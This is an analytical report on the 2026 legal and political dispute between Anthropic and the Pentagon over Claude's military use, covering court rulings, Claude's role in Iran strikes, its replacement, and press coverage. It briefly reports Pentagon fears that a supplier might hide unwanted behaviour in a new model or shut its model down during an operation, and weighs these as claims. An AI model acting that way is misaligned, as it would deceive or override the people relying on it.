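The definition also determined which facts mattered. Lin looked for signs that Anthropic planned to sabotage military systems and found none. Katsas only needed to know whether Anthropic could control what Claude does, which the company admits. Anthropic's openness therefore helped its case in San Francisco, where it suggested that the company was not a saboteur, but not in Washington.

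The courts did disagree about the First Amendment, which applies to both designations. It is hard to see how Anthropic's speech could have caused one and not the other when Hegseth made them together. Lin treated the talks about surveillance and weapons as part of a public debate and thought Hegseth's insults revealed his motive. Katsas treated the talks as separate from the debate and disregarded the insults.

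The burden of proof explains part of this difference. Once Lin had found that speech was a substantial reason for the measures, the government had to prove that it would have taken equally severe measures without the speech, and it could not do so. Katsas found no causal link between the speech and the measures, so the government did not have to prove this.

Lin also had to explain a ban on commercial dealings that the government admitted was unlawful and an order to agencies with no military role. A refused Pentagon contract does not explain either one very well. Katsas was judging only an exclusion from Pentagon work. His explanation is most persuasive for that narrower measure, while Lin's is most persuasive for the two posts.

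The judges also differed in how far they trusted the Pentagon. According to CCIA, Lin wrote of an "empty invocation of national security", while the Washington majority wrote that such assessments called for "more deference". Lin compared the Pentagon's stated fear with what its officials were doing at the time, including the friendly email of 4 March. Katsas asked whether the file could support the fear. His approach is safer for judges who know little about war, but much less likely to catch an official whose stated reason is not the real one.

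### What the ruling means for contractors

The decision had little immediate effect because no court had suspended the section 4713 designation. But contractors lost hope that the restriction would end soon. Bot Mutiny reports that WIRED expected the label to stay in place indefinitely and both cases to face years of appeals.

Some had misunderstood their position since August. On 3 September, a week after Lin's ruling, Michael announced that Anthropic was still a designated risk for the Pentagon and "for the Defense Industrial Base", meaning the companies that supply it. His statement did not contradict the ruling, since the section 4713 designation was still in force, though the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) presented it as a contradiction. But the phrase "Defense Industrial Base" could suggest that defence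 companies had to stop using Claude altogether, not just in their work on Pentagon contracts.

The ruling may matter more to companies that have never used Claude. CCIA argues that under the ruling, a protection against foreign spying could be used for coercion in government purchasing. The group's members sell technology to the government, so they benefit from a narrow reading, but the concern is easy to illustrate.

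Suppose a company sells the Army a program that transcribes and translates phone calls. The company built it to reject recordings from American numbers unless the user enters the details of a court order, and discloses this in its sales brochure. The Army wants the block removed because it can legally listen to some of these calls without a court order, but the company refuses.

On the majority's reading, the company fits the definition because it controls its product's design in a way that denies the Army a function. If the secretary of defence also made the other findings that the law requires, he could bar the company from contracting directly with the Pentagon and from working on other companies' Pentagon contracts. On Henderson's reading, he could only buy a different program.

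The result is less clear if the company writes the same restriction into its licence but does not change the software. It could argue that it has manipulated nothing, since the program will transcribe whatever it receives. Katsas relied heavily on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which would help the company because its software has no such restrictions. But Anthropic's two limits were also contract terms, and Henderson thought the majority's reasoning applied to any supplier able to enforce its contract.

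Most licence disputes will never lead to a designation. The Pentagon has thousands of suppliers with restrictive terms, and it designated Anthropic only after months of argument over a product it considered vital. A supplier that knows it could lose all its defence work by refusing, including work for other contractors, may still give way sooner, even if the Pentagon never mentions the law.

The ruling also applies beyond the Pentagon, because the head of any executive agency can use section 4713. Congress gave these cases to the D.C. Circuit alone, so no other appeals court can adopt Henderson's reading. Only the full D.C. Circuit, the Supreme Court or Congress could change the result, and Congress could settle the question of motive by adding one word to the definition.

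### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel to reconsider its ruling or, failing that, asked for a rehearing en banc, which a majority of the court's active judges would have to approve. They normally do so only if a case is exceptionally important or a panel has departed from earlier decisions, and Anthropic says both are true here.

Anthropic's lead argument for rehearing concerns the statute. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company wrote that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors, without requiring evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argued again that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company warned that American companies now risk punishment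 for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

"Virtually unchecked" is a little strong, because an agency head must still make the required findings and a court can review them. But the majority accepted brief findings from Hegseth and excused any mistake over notice, which raises the question of how weak a case would have to be before judges rejected it.

Anthropic also says that the decision conflicts with Lin's. This is a weaker reason for a rehearing, since a trial judge's ruling does not bind an appeals court and the majority had already explained that Lin was applying a different statute. The conflict over free speech is harder to reconcile. Anthropic's claim that the decision conflicts with the D.C. Circuit's own precedents may be a stronger reason. A plausible example of such a precedent is the Hesai decision, in which the court required the Pentagon to hear from a company first.

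On 20 October several groups of supporters, including one led by former CIA director Leon Panetta, urged the full court to take the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will probably agree to a rehearing. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full D.C. Circuit reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive. These cases show that the full court is willing to overrule such panels, but they are weak evidence for the forecast, because appeals courts reject most rehearing requests and three successes don't show how many similar requests failed. Better reasons to expect a rehearing are that one judge dissented, the majority's definition is broad, and no other appeals court can correct it.

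The petition was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November, and the September ruling still stood. If the full court takes the case, it will ordinarily set aside the panel's judgment while it rehears the case, but the designation would stay in force unless the judges also suspended it. If the full court refuses, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

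## The removal of Claude and the government's other dealings with Anthropic

When the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September 2026, Claude was almost gone from the military's classified networks. Removing it had taken about seven months. During that time, the military used Claude in a war, and other parts of the government dealt with Anthropic in ways that were hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's position.

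### Claude in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". The Pentagon was still allowed to use Claude because Trump had given it six months to phase the model out, although the headline of The Guardian's *US military reportedly used Claude in Iran strikes despite Trump’s ban* (2026) could suggest that the military disobeyed him.

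Much of this work went through the Maven Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits Maven with helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the system existed. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* puts the total at more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. These figures are for the whole campaign and don't show how much Claude contributed.

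Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude was an add-on. Before a strike, intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places not to hit, such as schools. Specialists match weapons to targets, a lawyer advises the commander, and planners turn the result into orders for the units. Maven speeds up several of these steps, but the parts of it that combine data and assess bomb damage are older than any large language model. On this account, Claude helped the parts work together and made them easier to use, without recommending targets itself. Lauren Kahn similarly described it as a chatbot sitting "on top" of other software, with no connection to weapons, in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*

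By contrast, The News' *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), which carries a Washington Post report, describes Claude as central to the campaign. The two descriptions may conflict less than they seem to, since a tool that recommends no targets can still save planners a lot of time. "Target identification" is harder to reconcile with Defense One's account, and the military has not published enough to settle the question.

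The wartime use of Claude shows that the Pentagon needed it. In mid-February an official had admitted to Axios that competitors were "just behind" in specialised government work. The wartime use is weaker evidence that the Pentagon did not think Anthropic dangerous, because planners could not have rebuilt their software overnight, and a department that feared what Anthropic might put into its next model could reasonably keep using a copy it had already tested. The use is harder to reconcile with Michael's warning that Anthropic might shut Claude down during an operation, because a shutdown would do the most harm during a war.

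### The school in Minab and the two limits

On the first day of the war, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed an estimated 120 children. Defense One puts the total death toll at 175 and reports that a preliminary Pentagon investigation traced the strike to outdated information. The building had once belonged to the military base next door but was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, a change the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed.

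That error could have led to the same strike without any AI. Press reports linked Claude to the attack because Maven contained it, but they did not establish what Claude did in this case. In May a senior defence official declined to tell Bloomberg whether AI had played any role, citing the investigation.

*Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei, in a Bloomberg interview in June, called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" and said he did not know what part Claude had played. He added that such a use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human makes the final decision. *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) quotes that remark and reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements" while ranking it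 first overall.

Amodei interprets his own limits correctly. If an officer approved the strike, the weapon was not fully autonomous, and the surveillance limit does not apply to a target in Iran. Anthropic's terms therefore allowed Claude to help prepare thousands of strikes, as long as people made the final decisions.

The remark fits less well with Amodei's argument about reliability. He opposed fully autonomous weapons because current models make mistakes, but an officer who has to approve targets very quickly may not catch those mistakes. Defense One argues that Maven let the military produce targets faster than people could check them, and that Amodei overlooks this problem by emphasizing reliability. Requiring a human decision protects civilians only if that person has the time and information to reject a bad target.

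Amodei's ignorance also fits Anthropic's account of its technical position, because a company that cannot find out months later whether the military used its model in a particular strike could not veto a strike.

### Why replacing a model is slow

The Pentagon knew that removing Claude would be difficult. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026), published on 16 February, quoted a senior official who predicted that disentangling Claude would be "an enormous pain in the ass" and promised to make Anthropic "pay a price for forcing our hand like this". The official was complaining about how hard it would be to leave, as a customer might about a supplier it needs and resents, and did not mention sabotage in the quoted remark.

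A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was simple to swap models. Replacing what people have built around the old model is harder. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says that Maven used prompts and workflows made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to two people familiar with the system. One of them told Reuters that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software.

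Suppose a workflow gives Claude 200 intelligence reports and asks for a table of vehicle sightings, which another program puts on a map. A replacement model might write the coordinates in a different format, or combine two sightings that Claude would have kept apart. The mapping program might then stop working or, worse, put a vehicle in the wrong place without warning. Engineers therefore have to test the whole workflow again, even if the new model is better than Claude.

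Security approval adds time. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

Staff must also learn how the new model fails. Users who had worked with Claude for months knew which answers to double-check. Kahn worried that, early in the transition, they would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

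Some people also deliberately delayed removing Claude. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay too, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle. Other staff obeyed at once and went back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel.

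### ChatGPT and Grok in Maven

The Pentagon began testing alternatives at the start of March, three days after Hegseth's post. The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, describes how 25 "power users" from five regional military commands compared models from OpenAI, Google and others on a platform separate from Maven. The models gave different answers to the same prompts, and users got better results when they adapted their prompts to each model. A senior official said the alternatives had met less resistance than expected, but would not give rankings or measurements.

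By mid-June, the military had apparently used at least one competitor's model in war too. A senior Pentagon official said that the military had used Grok in strikes on Iran, according to *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026), the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's version of a news agency report.

On 10 September Michael told reporters that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved off Claude "months ago". Vincent reports that Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them". In March a contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both may have been right at the time, because all the companies released new models between March and September. But Michael wanted the change to look like a success, and the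 Pentagon has published no test results that would allow a comparison.

Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours' work on government systems. The official was mostly complaining about GenAI.mil, the unclassified platform, which did not allow the official to build agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) or connect the AI to an email inbox. The remark does not show that Claude is better than the models that replaced it in Maven.

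If Maven moved months before September, the change took much less time than Saunders had predicted, and the Pentagon's dependence on Claude, though serious in February, did not last long. The faster security approvals that followed the dispute probably sped up the change.

### The 90% figure and the end of the phase-out

Michael also said on 10 September that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, gives the same figure. Neither report explains what the 90% measures, which could be computer systems, users or the volume of requests. The remaining work might have been a few neglected programs or some of the hardest work to move.

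On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Other sources said Claude had still been running the week before. Both could be true if the last systems changed over in the days before the statement. Or the Pentagon may have withdrawn its permission to use Claude before every office had removed it.

*美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a South Korean report based on the BBC's, puts the delay at about two months from a target of the end of August. That seems too long. The original deadline of 2 September was only about five weeks before the BBC's report, and the Pentagon was less than a week late by the revised deadline of 29 September. This was quick for a department where, as Kahn put it, installing Microsoft Office can take months.

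### Mythos, the National Security Agency and the White House

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos. The Pentagon had declared all of Anthropic's covered products a supply-chain risk. The NSA collects foreign electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, so it has obvious uses for a model that is good at finding software flaws.

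An agency's decision to start using Mythos is stronger evidence against the Pentagon's stated fear than the use of Claude in Iran. By the summer, the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might hide unwanted behaviour in a new model. The military had kept its old copies of Claude because it could not replace them at once, but an agency that began using Mythos was choosing a new model from the same company.

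The agency's decision may be defensible. A specialist can check a flaw that Mythos reports before acting on it, whereas a commander may have to rely on a model's answer immediately. The agency may also have wanted to know what Mythos could do before an enemy had anything similar. Mythos could plausibly have qualified for an exemption from the removal order. On this view, the government thought Anthropic risky in some jobs and indispensable in others. That position is reasonable, but much narrower than a designation covering all the company's products.

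Mythos also improved Anthropic's relations with the White House. The company held talks with the administration that spring, and Bloomberg saw signs of "de-escalation" after the model's release. Judge Lin later cited the talks about Mythos as a reason to doubt the government's fear of sabotage. The talks suggest that the White House regarded Anthropic mainly as a company whose technology it needed to understand and perhaps use.

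The Pentagon was much less interested in reconciliation. In May, Michael told Bloomberg Television that negotiations were on hold because Anthropic was challenging the designation in court. He expected competitors to release models with "similar capabilities" to Mythos every month or two. Even if he was right about competitors, his reason for refusing to talk had little to do with security. A lawsuit gives officials a reason to be careful about what they put in writing, but it doesn't make a supplier more likely to tamper with its software.

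### The forced withdrawal of two models in June

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which limit the technology that American companies may provide to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Iran Herald's *Amazon voiced security worries over Anthropic AI models* names them as Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Companies that sell access to models over the internet have customers in many countries, which may be why such a rule could take the models off the market altogether.

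The warning came from one of Anthropic's partners. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces the episode to a phone call from Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, who had raised security concerns about the models with senior officials. Amazon owns a large stake in Anthropic and would normally lose money if Anthropic could not sell its products. This makes the concern more credible than a complaint from an ordinary competitor, although Amazon also develops its own AI models.

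Hegseth took the opportunity to defend his earlier decision, saying that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out, according to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (*Шеф Пентагона заявил, что Anthropic выгнали из ведомства не зря*, 2026). But the June restrictions do not support the case he had made in March. The Pentagon had worried that Anthropic would interfere with what its military customers wanted to do, whereas an export control addresses the danger that the wrong people will get hold of a powerful technology. Even a loyal company could create that danger by building a very capable model and selling it widely.

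The government allowed both models to return on 1 July, less than three weeks later. It was also cautious about OpenAI, a company the Pentagon trusted. Lawfare reported in October that OpenAI had initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The government treated Anthropic more harshly by forcing it to withdraw models it had already released, but officials were plainly worried about advanced models in general.

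The Commerce Department forced Anthropic's best models off the market, but it did not reliably side with the Pentagon against the company afterwards. Less than three months later, on 3 September, Michael reaffirmed the designation after comments about Anthropic by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, described the administration as "not entirely aligned" on Anthropic.

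### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on AI, which the administration prefers to call "super intelligence". The Pentagon's deadline for removing Claude fell on the same day, four days after the Washington court upheld the designation.

Anthropic is one of the companies carrying out the accord. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic had agreed, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, to form an internal safety team and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Of the six, only Anthropic and Meta were missing from the Pentagon's May list.

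The White House asked the same of Anthropic as of its competitors. Asking for safety teams and auditors makes sense if the government thinks any company's most powerful models could be dangerous, and it does not imply that Anthropic is more likely than the others to betray its customers. The accord does show that the White House was willing to work with a company that the Pentagon still called a threat to national security. It does not show that the government needed Anthropic as a supplier, because it is not a purchase contract.

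Three weeks after the accord, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Anthropic and the Pentagon were still at an impasse over the military's demand for unrestricted use.

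## How the press read the exclusion, and whether Anthropic was isolated

The Pentagon did not mention Anthropic when it announced its agreements on 1 May 2026, but most news reports did. The wording of some reports and headlines that week suggested that the company was alone, which was largely true of its dealings with the Pentagon but much less true of its dealings with anyone else.

### The wording and where it came from

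The news agencies were fairly restrained. One copy of AP's story called Anthropic "a company not on the list". Another, the Altoona Mirror's *Pentagon to use AI on classified systems after tech deals* (2026), used the slightly stronger "notably absent", as did Breaking Defense. AFP's *Pentagon signs classified AI deals with tech giants, snubs Anthropic* (2026) went further with "pointedly excludes", which implies that the Pentagon meant the omission as a message. That was AFP's inference, though a fair one after Michael's remarks on CNBC that morning about an unwilling partner.

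The phrase "freezes out" comes from the headline of a report in the defence publication Military Times, *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026), which Air Force Times also carried. In the article itself, Noury wrote only that Anthropic was "notably absent", and described "signs of rapprochement" with the White House.

A site that reposts other outlets' reports ran a Reuters story under the headline *Anthropic Remains Lone Holdout As Pentagon Signs Up Seven AI Firms* (2026). The phrase "lone holdout" does not appear in the Reuters text, where the wording is "notably excludes". Dawn ran the same text under the headline *Pentagon expands AI partnerships, sidelines Anthropic*.

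These headlines differ on who was responsible. "Freezes out" and "sidelines" imply that the Pentagon was, while "holdout" implies that Anthropic was. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) blames neither, since its full headline ends "after Anthropic fallout". Both sides had made a choice. "Lone" is also doubtful, because Meta was missing from the list as well, although it is not known to have refused anything.

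The origin of "increasingly isolated" is less certain. GigaLaw's *Seven AI Companies Agree to Deploy Tech on Pentagon Networks*, a two-sentence news summary, includes the phrase without attribution, and its first sentence is nearly the same as that of the Washington Post's story. Political Bytes, a site that calls itself an "AI-Powered Newsroom", also used the phrase in *Seven Major AI Companies Agree to Deploy Technology in Classified Pentagon Networks* (2026), and the page's web address contains the Post's headline. The phrase therefore probably began in some version of the Post's story.

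However, it is missing from the syndicated copy, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Top AI companies agree to work with Pentagon on secret data* (2026). There, the Post wrote that many leading AI researchers had "rallied around Anthropic's position" but that other corporate leaders had "taken a different path". This describes a divided industry in which Anthropic had considerable support. Readers of only the two-sentence summary would have got a different impression.

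### What reporters knew and what they inferred

In CNN's *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic*, Valinsky wrote that signing so many competitors "could give the Trump administration some leverage" and that Anthropic was missing out on "substantial revenue". The claim about leverage had good support, because the New York Times had reported that defence officials hoped the agreements would make Anthropic give way. The claim about revenue was more of a guess, since the Pentagon had announced no prices and its spokesperson would not discuss the financial terms with the Post. IBTimes UK's *The Pentagon Signs 7 Tech Giants for Classified AI Deployment* made both claims more strongly, suggesting that the administration "may have gained the upper hand" and that competitors had "massive new revenue streams".

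The Wall Street Journal was more careful. It wrote that much of Silicon Valley was accepting terms Anthropic had rejected, which describes what the other companies did but leaves open where Anthropic stood as a result. The Greek newspaper To Vima carried the report as *Top AI companies agree to Pentagon deals for classified work*.

The technology press focused more on what the agreements meant for AI. TechRadar's *7 of the biggest names in AI* cites Anthropic's absence as a reason to ask "uncomfortable questions" about military AI. The Next Web's *Seven AI companies signed the Pentagon's terms* concludes that any AI company that limits military use "will be replaced by one that does not". That conclusion is too strong, because OpenAI had published three red lines and kept its agreement. A fairer conclusion is that a supplier could negotiate some limits if it also accepted the "any lawful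 use" term.

Several of these reports also contain evidence that Anthropic was not isolated. Noury, AFP and the German broadcaster DW (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*) all mentioned Amodei's recent talks at the White House. After the meeting, on 17 April, Trump told CNBC that a deal with the company was "possible" and that he liked "high-IQ people". The New York Times report in the Miami Herald describes White House officials pushing for a compromise. It adds that both sides gained from the fight, since Anthropic won support in Silicon Valley and Hegseth was able to attack its leaders as ideological.

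Later headlines changed with each ruling. The day after Judge Lin's August judgment, Open Magazine's *The Claude War* said in its full headline that Anthropic had taken on the Pentagon "and Won". Four weeks later, Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. Each was a reasonable description of the ruling it covered, but neither ruling settled the whole dispute.

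### Isolation from Pentagon contracts

"Isolated" can mean at least four things here: that Anthropic had no Pentagon contracts, that it had no working relationship with the rest of the government, that it had no allies among other companies and people in its field, or that customers and investors were leaving it.

Anthropic was isolated in the first sense, and became more so as the year went on. On 1 May, intelligence analysts still depended on its models. By 5 October, the appeals court had upheld the designation, and the Pentagon said it had stopped using the company's products.

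The main exception was Mythos. The National Security Agency was reportedly using it in the spring, and the New York Times wrote that military and intelligence agencies were testing its ability to find security flaws. Michael told CNBC on 1 May that Mythos was a "separate national security moment", which let him treat the model as a special case without changing his position on the company.

### Isolation from the rest of government

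Other parts of the government had wanted to keep Anthropic even before May. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in late March that some federal leaders privately wanted its AI for warfare and cyber defence. They thought Anthropic was a big reason the United States was probably 6 to 12 months ahead of China in using AI for national defence.

In April, Amodei met with Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. Tech Brew's *Washington just can't quit Anthropic* (2026) joked that the Pentagon wanted the company dead but the rest of the government "didn't get the memo". Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter described the White House as "inching toward welcoming Anthropic back" because its best models were "too powerful to ignore".

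Officials had a difficult relationship with Anthropic but did not ignore it. They restricted its products and also negotiated its safety commitments. On the day of the Pentagon's announcement, the New York Times reported that the White House was resisting Anthropic's plan to give dozens more companies access to Mythos, mainly because of the security risks. In June the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models off the market, but by December the company was helping to carry out the White House accord.

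These talks are weaker evidence about sales. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that at least five agencies, including the departments of Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, were using or testing Claude before the dispute became a formal ban. The March injunction let civilian agencies return to Claude but did not require them to, and an agency might have found another supplier by then. The New York Times had thought it "all but certain" that the administration would reverse Trump's order to stop using Anthropic, but Lin permanently blocked the order instead.

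### Other companies and the court briefs

Anthropic was nearly alone among the leading AI companies on contract terms. In February, Elon Musk and other Trump allies in the technology industry used the dispute to promote their own companies to the Pentagon. By May, Anthropic's main competitors had all accepted the term it refused.

According to the Wall Street Journal, many of the signers had said their agreements included commitments against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Washington Post read part of one new agreement, in which the Pentagon promises to follow both a Biden-era policy on human oversight of weapons and the laws protecting Americans from "unauthorized domestic surveillance". Like OpenAI's clause on weapons, these are promises to follow existing rules. Anthropic shared a stated aim with many of its competitors but wanted a stricter ban.

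The lawsuits give a better idea of who was willing to support Anthropic in public. The D.C. Circuit docket for 22 April, just over a week before the May announcement, lists 15 briefs supporting Anthropic from people and groups outside the case.

| Kind of supporter | Who filed for Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Workers at competitors | Employees of OpenAI and Google, in their personal capacities |
| Technology trade groups | TechNet, SIIA, CCIA and ITI in a joint brief; ACT, an association of app companies |
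| Former defence and security officials | Former service secretaries; former senior national security officials; Leon Panetta with the Institute for Security and Technology |
| Lawyers and civil liberties groups | 149 former judges; ACLU with CDT; the Cato Institute, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and others; Alan Rozenshtein |
| Investors | The Freedom Economy Business Association, with investment firms and foundations |
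| Religious groups | Catholic theologians and ethicists; Faith Family Technology Network |
| Policy groups and commentators | Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation; Foundation for American Innovation with others |

The Pentagon had one supporting brief, which Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed the next day.

The former service secretaries, civilians who once ran the army, navy or air force, are particularly useful allies for Anthropic because they know how the military buys equipment and are hard to accuse of indifference to its needs. Retired senior officers joined their first brief in March, although the title of the April version names only the secretaries. Some of this support lasted into October, when Panetta's group backed the request for a rehearing.

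The count of 15 briefs to one is strong evidence that Anthropic had allies against the designation, but weaker evidence that they agreed with the two limits or supported its refusal. A civil liberties group may object to the government punishing speech, whatever the speech was about. A trade group may fear that the Pentagon will treat one of its members the same way next. Both can oppose the designation and still think Anthropic should have signed the contract.

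The OpenAI and Google employees signed for themselves, and none of the eight companies on the May list filed a brief in its own name in that court. A company that sells to the Pentagon may prefer to let its trade association object. Duffy, in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, complained that industry leaders stayed silent, but BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push* reports that the industry "vocally supported" the company. These accounts may differ because workers and trade groups spoke up while many chief executives did not. Sam Altman was a partial exception, since OpenAI had opposed the designation while taking the contract.

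Employees' opinions mattered to the Pentagon. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) reports that defence officials were furious about Amodei's February statement because they thought he was partly addressing engineers at rival companies. They worried that this could "poison the well" for the department's later dealings with those companies. But employees' sympathy had limited power. Google signed its classified agreement five days after its employees filed their brief.

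The clearest description of Anthropic as isolated came on 29 July, almost three months after the May announcement, when Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) called it the "most isolated AI leader". The article was mostly about matters other than the Pentagon agreements. Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that had declined to sign an open letter about open models led by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Axios also reported that the company's "idiosyncrasies" had strained its relations with developers, policymakers and partners. This is evidence that Anthropic was isolated within the industry, but the company could have refused to sign the letter even if it had been on the Pentagon's list, so we can learn little from the episode about the exclusion's effects.

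### Customers and investors

In February and March there was good reason to think Anthropic might lose a lot of business. It earns most of its money by selling to other companies, and Semafor's *Hours after Pentagon bans Anthropic, OpenAI strikes defense deal* pointed out that many of them do military work or might want to. Toropin reported in March that Lockheed Martin was turning to other suppliers. BGR cited an estimate from court documents that the designation could cost Anthropic $5 billion.

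Anthropic's largest investors did little to help it in public. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*, reported on 4 March that they had stayed silent, and that Anthropic had come up in a recent meeting between Hegseth and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Amazon had invested billions in Anthropic, which was also the biggest user of its AI chips, but Amazon also wanted Pentagon business and was included in the May agreements. Its silence is understandable and does not amount to withdrawing its investment.

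Anthropic was growing very fast, according to the available figures. The Next Web reported in May that its valuation had risen to about $900 billion, from $380 billion in February. It put the company's revenue run rate, a yearly figure projected from recent sales, at about $30 billion, and called the commercial consequences of the dispute "negligible" so far. By late July, Axios was describing Anthropic as the world's most valuable startup and saying that its upcoming stock market listing might value it at a trillion dollars.

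The lost Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or about a third of 1% of that run rate. The three deals that collapsed in March, together worth more than $180 million, were also small by comparison. A $5 billion loss, about a sixth of a year's revenue, would have been serious. Future military work could also be worth much more than the old agreement, because Congress set aside a large sum for AI and offensive cyber operations in 2025, as Valinsky noted.

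These figures make it very unlikely that customers and investors abandoned Anthropic as a group. Anthropic may still have lost business because of the dispute, since a company can lose defence customers and grow if it gains others faster. The figures may also reflect the announcement of Mythos during the same months and the March injunction, which suspended most of the government's measures. Some customers may even have chosen Claude because of the dispute. Most of the reported rise in Anthropic's valuation came before the May agreements, so the valuation can't isolate their effect.

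A better test would compare Anthropic's sales to defence contractors with its sales to similar companies that do no military work, before and after February. If sales to the contractors grew much more slowly, the designation would be the likely reason. The effect of being left off the May list would be harder to measure, because the designation already kept Claude out of Pentagon work.

Evidence about the general public is even weaker. The New York Times and the Washington Post described support for Anthropic in Silicon Valley and among AI researchers, but neither cited an opinion poll in its report on the May agreements. The high App Store ranking that Amodei mentioned to employees in March suggests that the dispute did not deter people from using Claude. But people may download an app because it is in the news, whatever they think of the company's position on weapons and surveillance.
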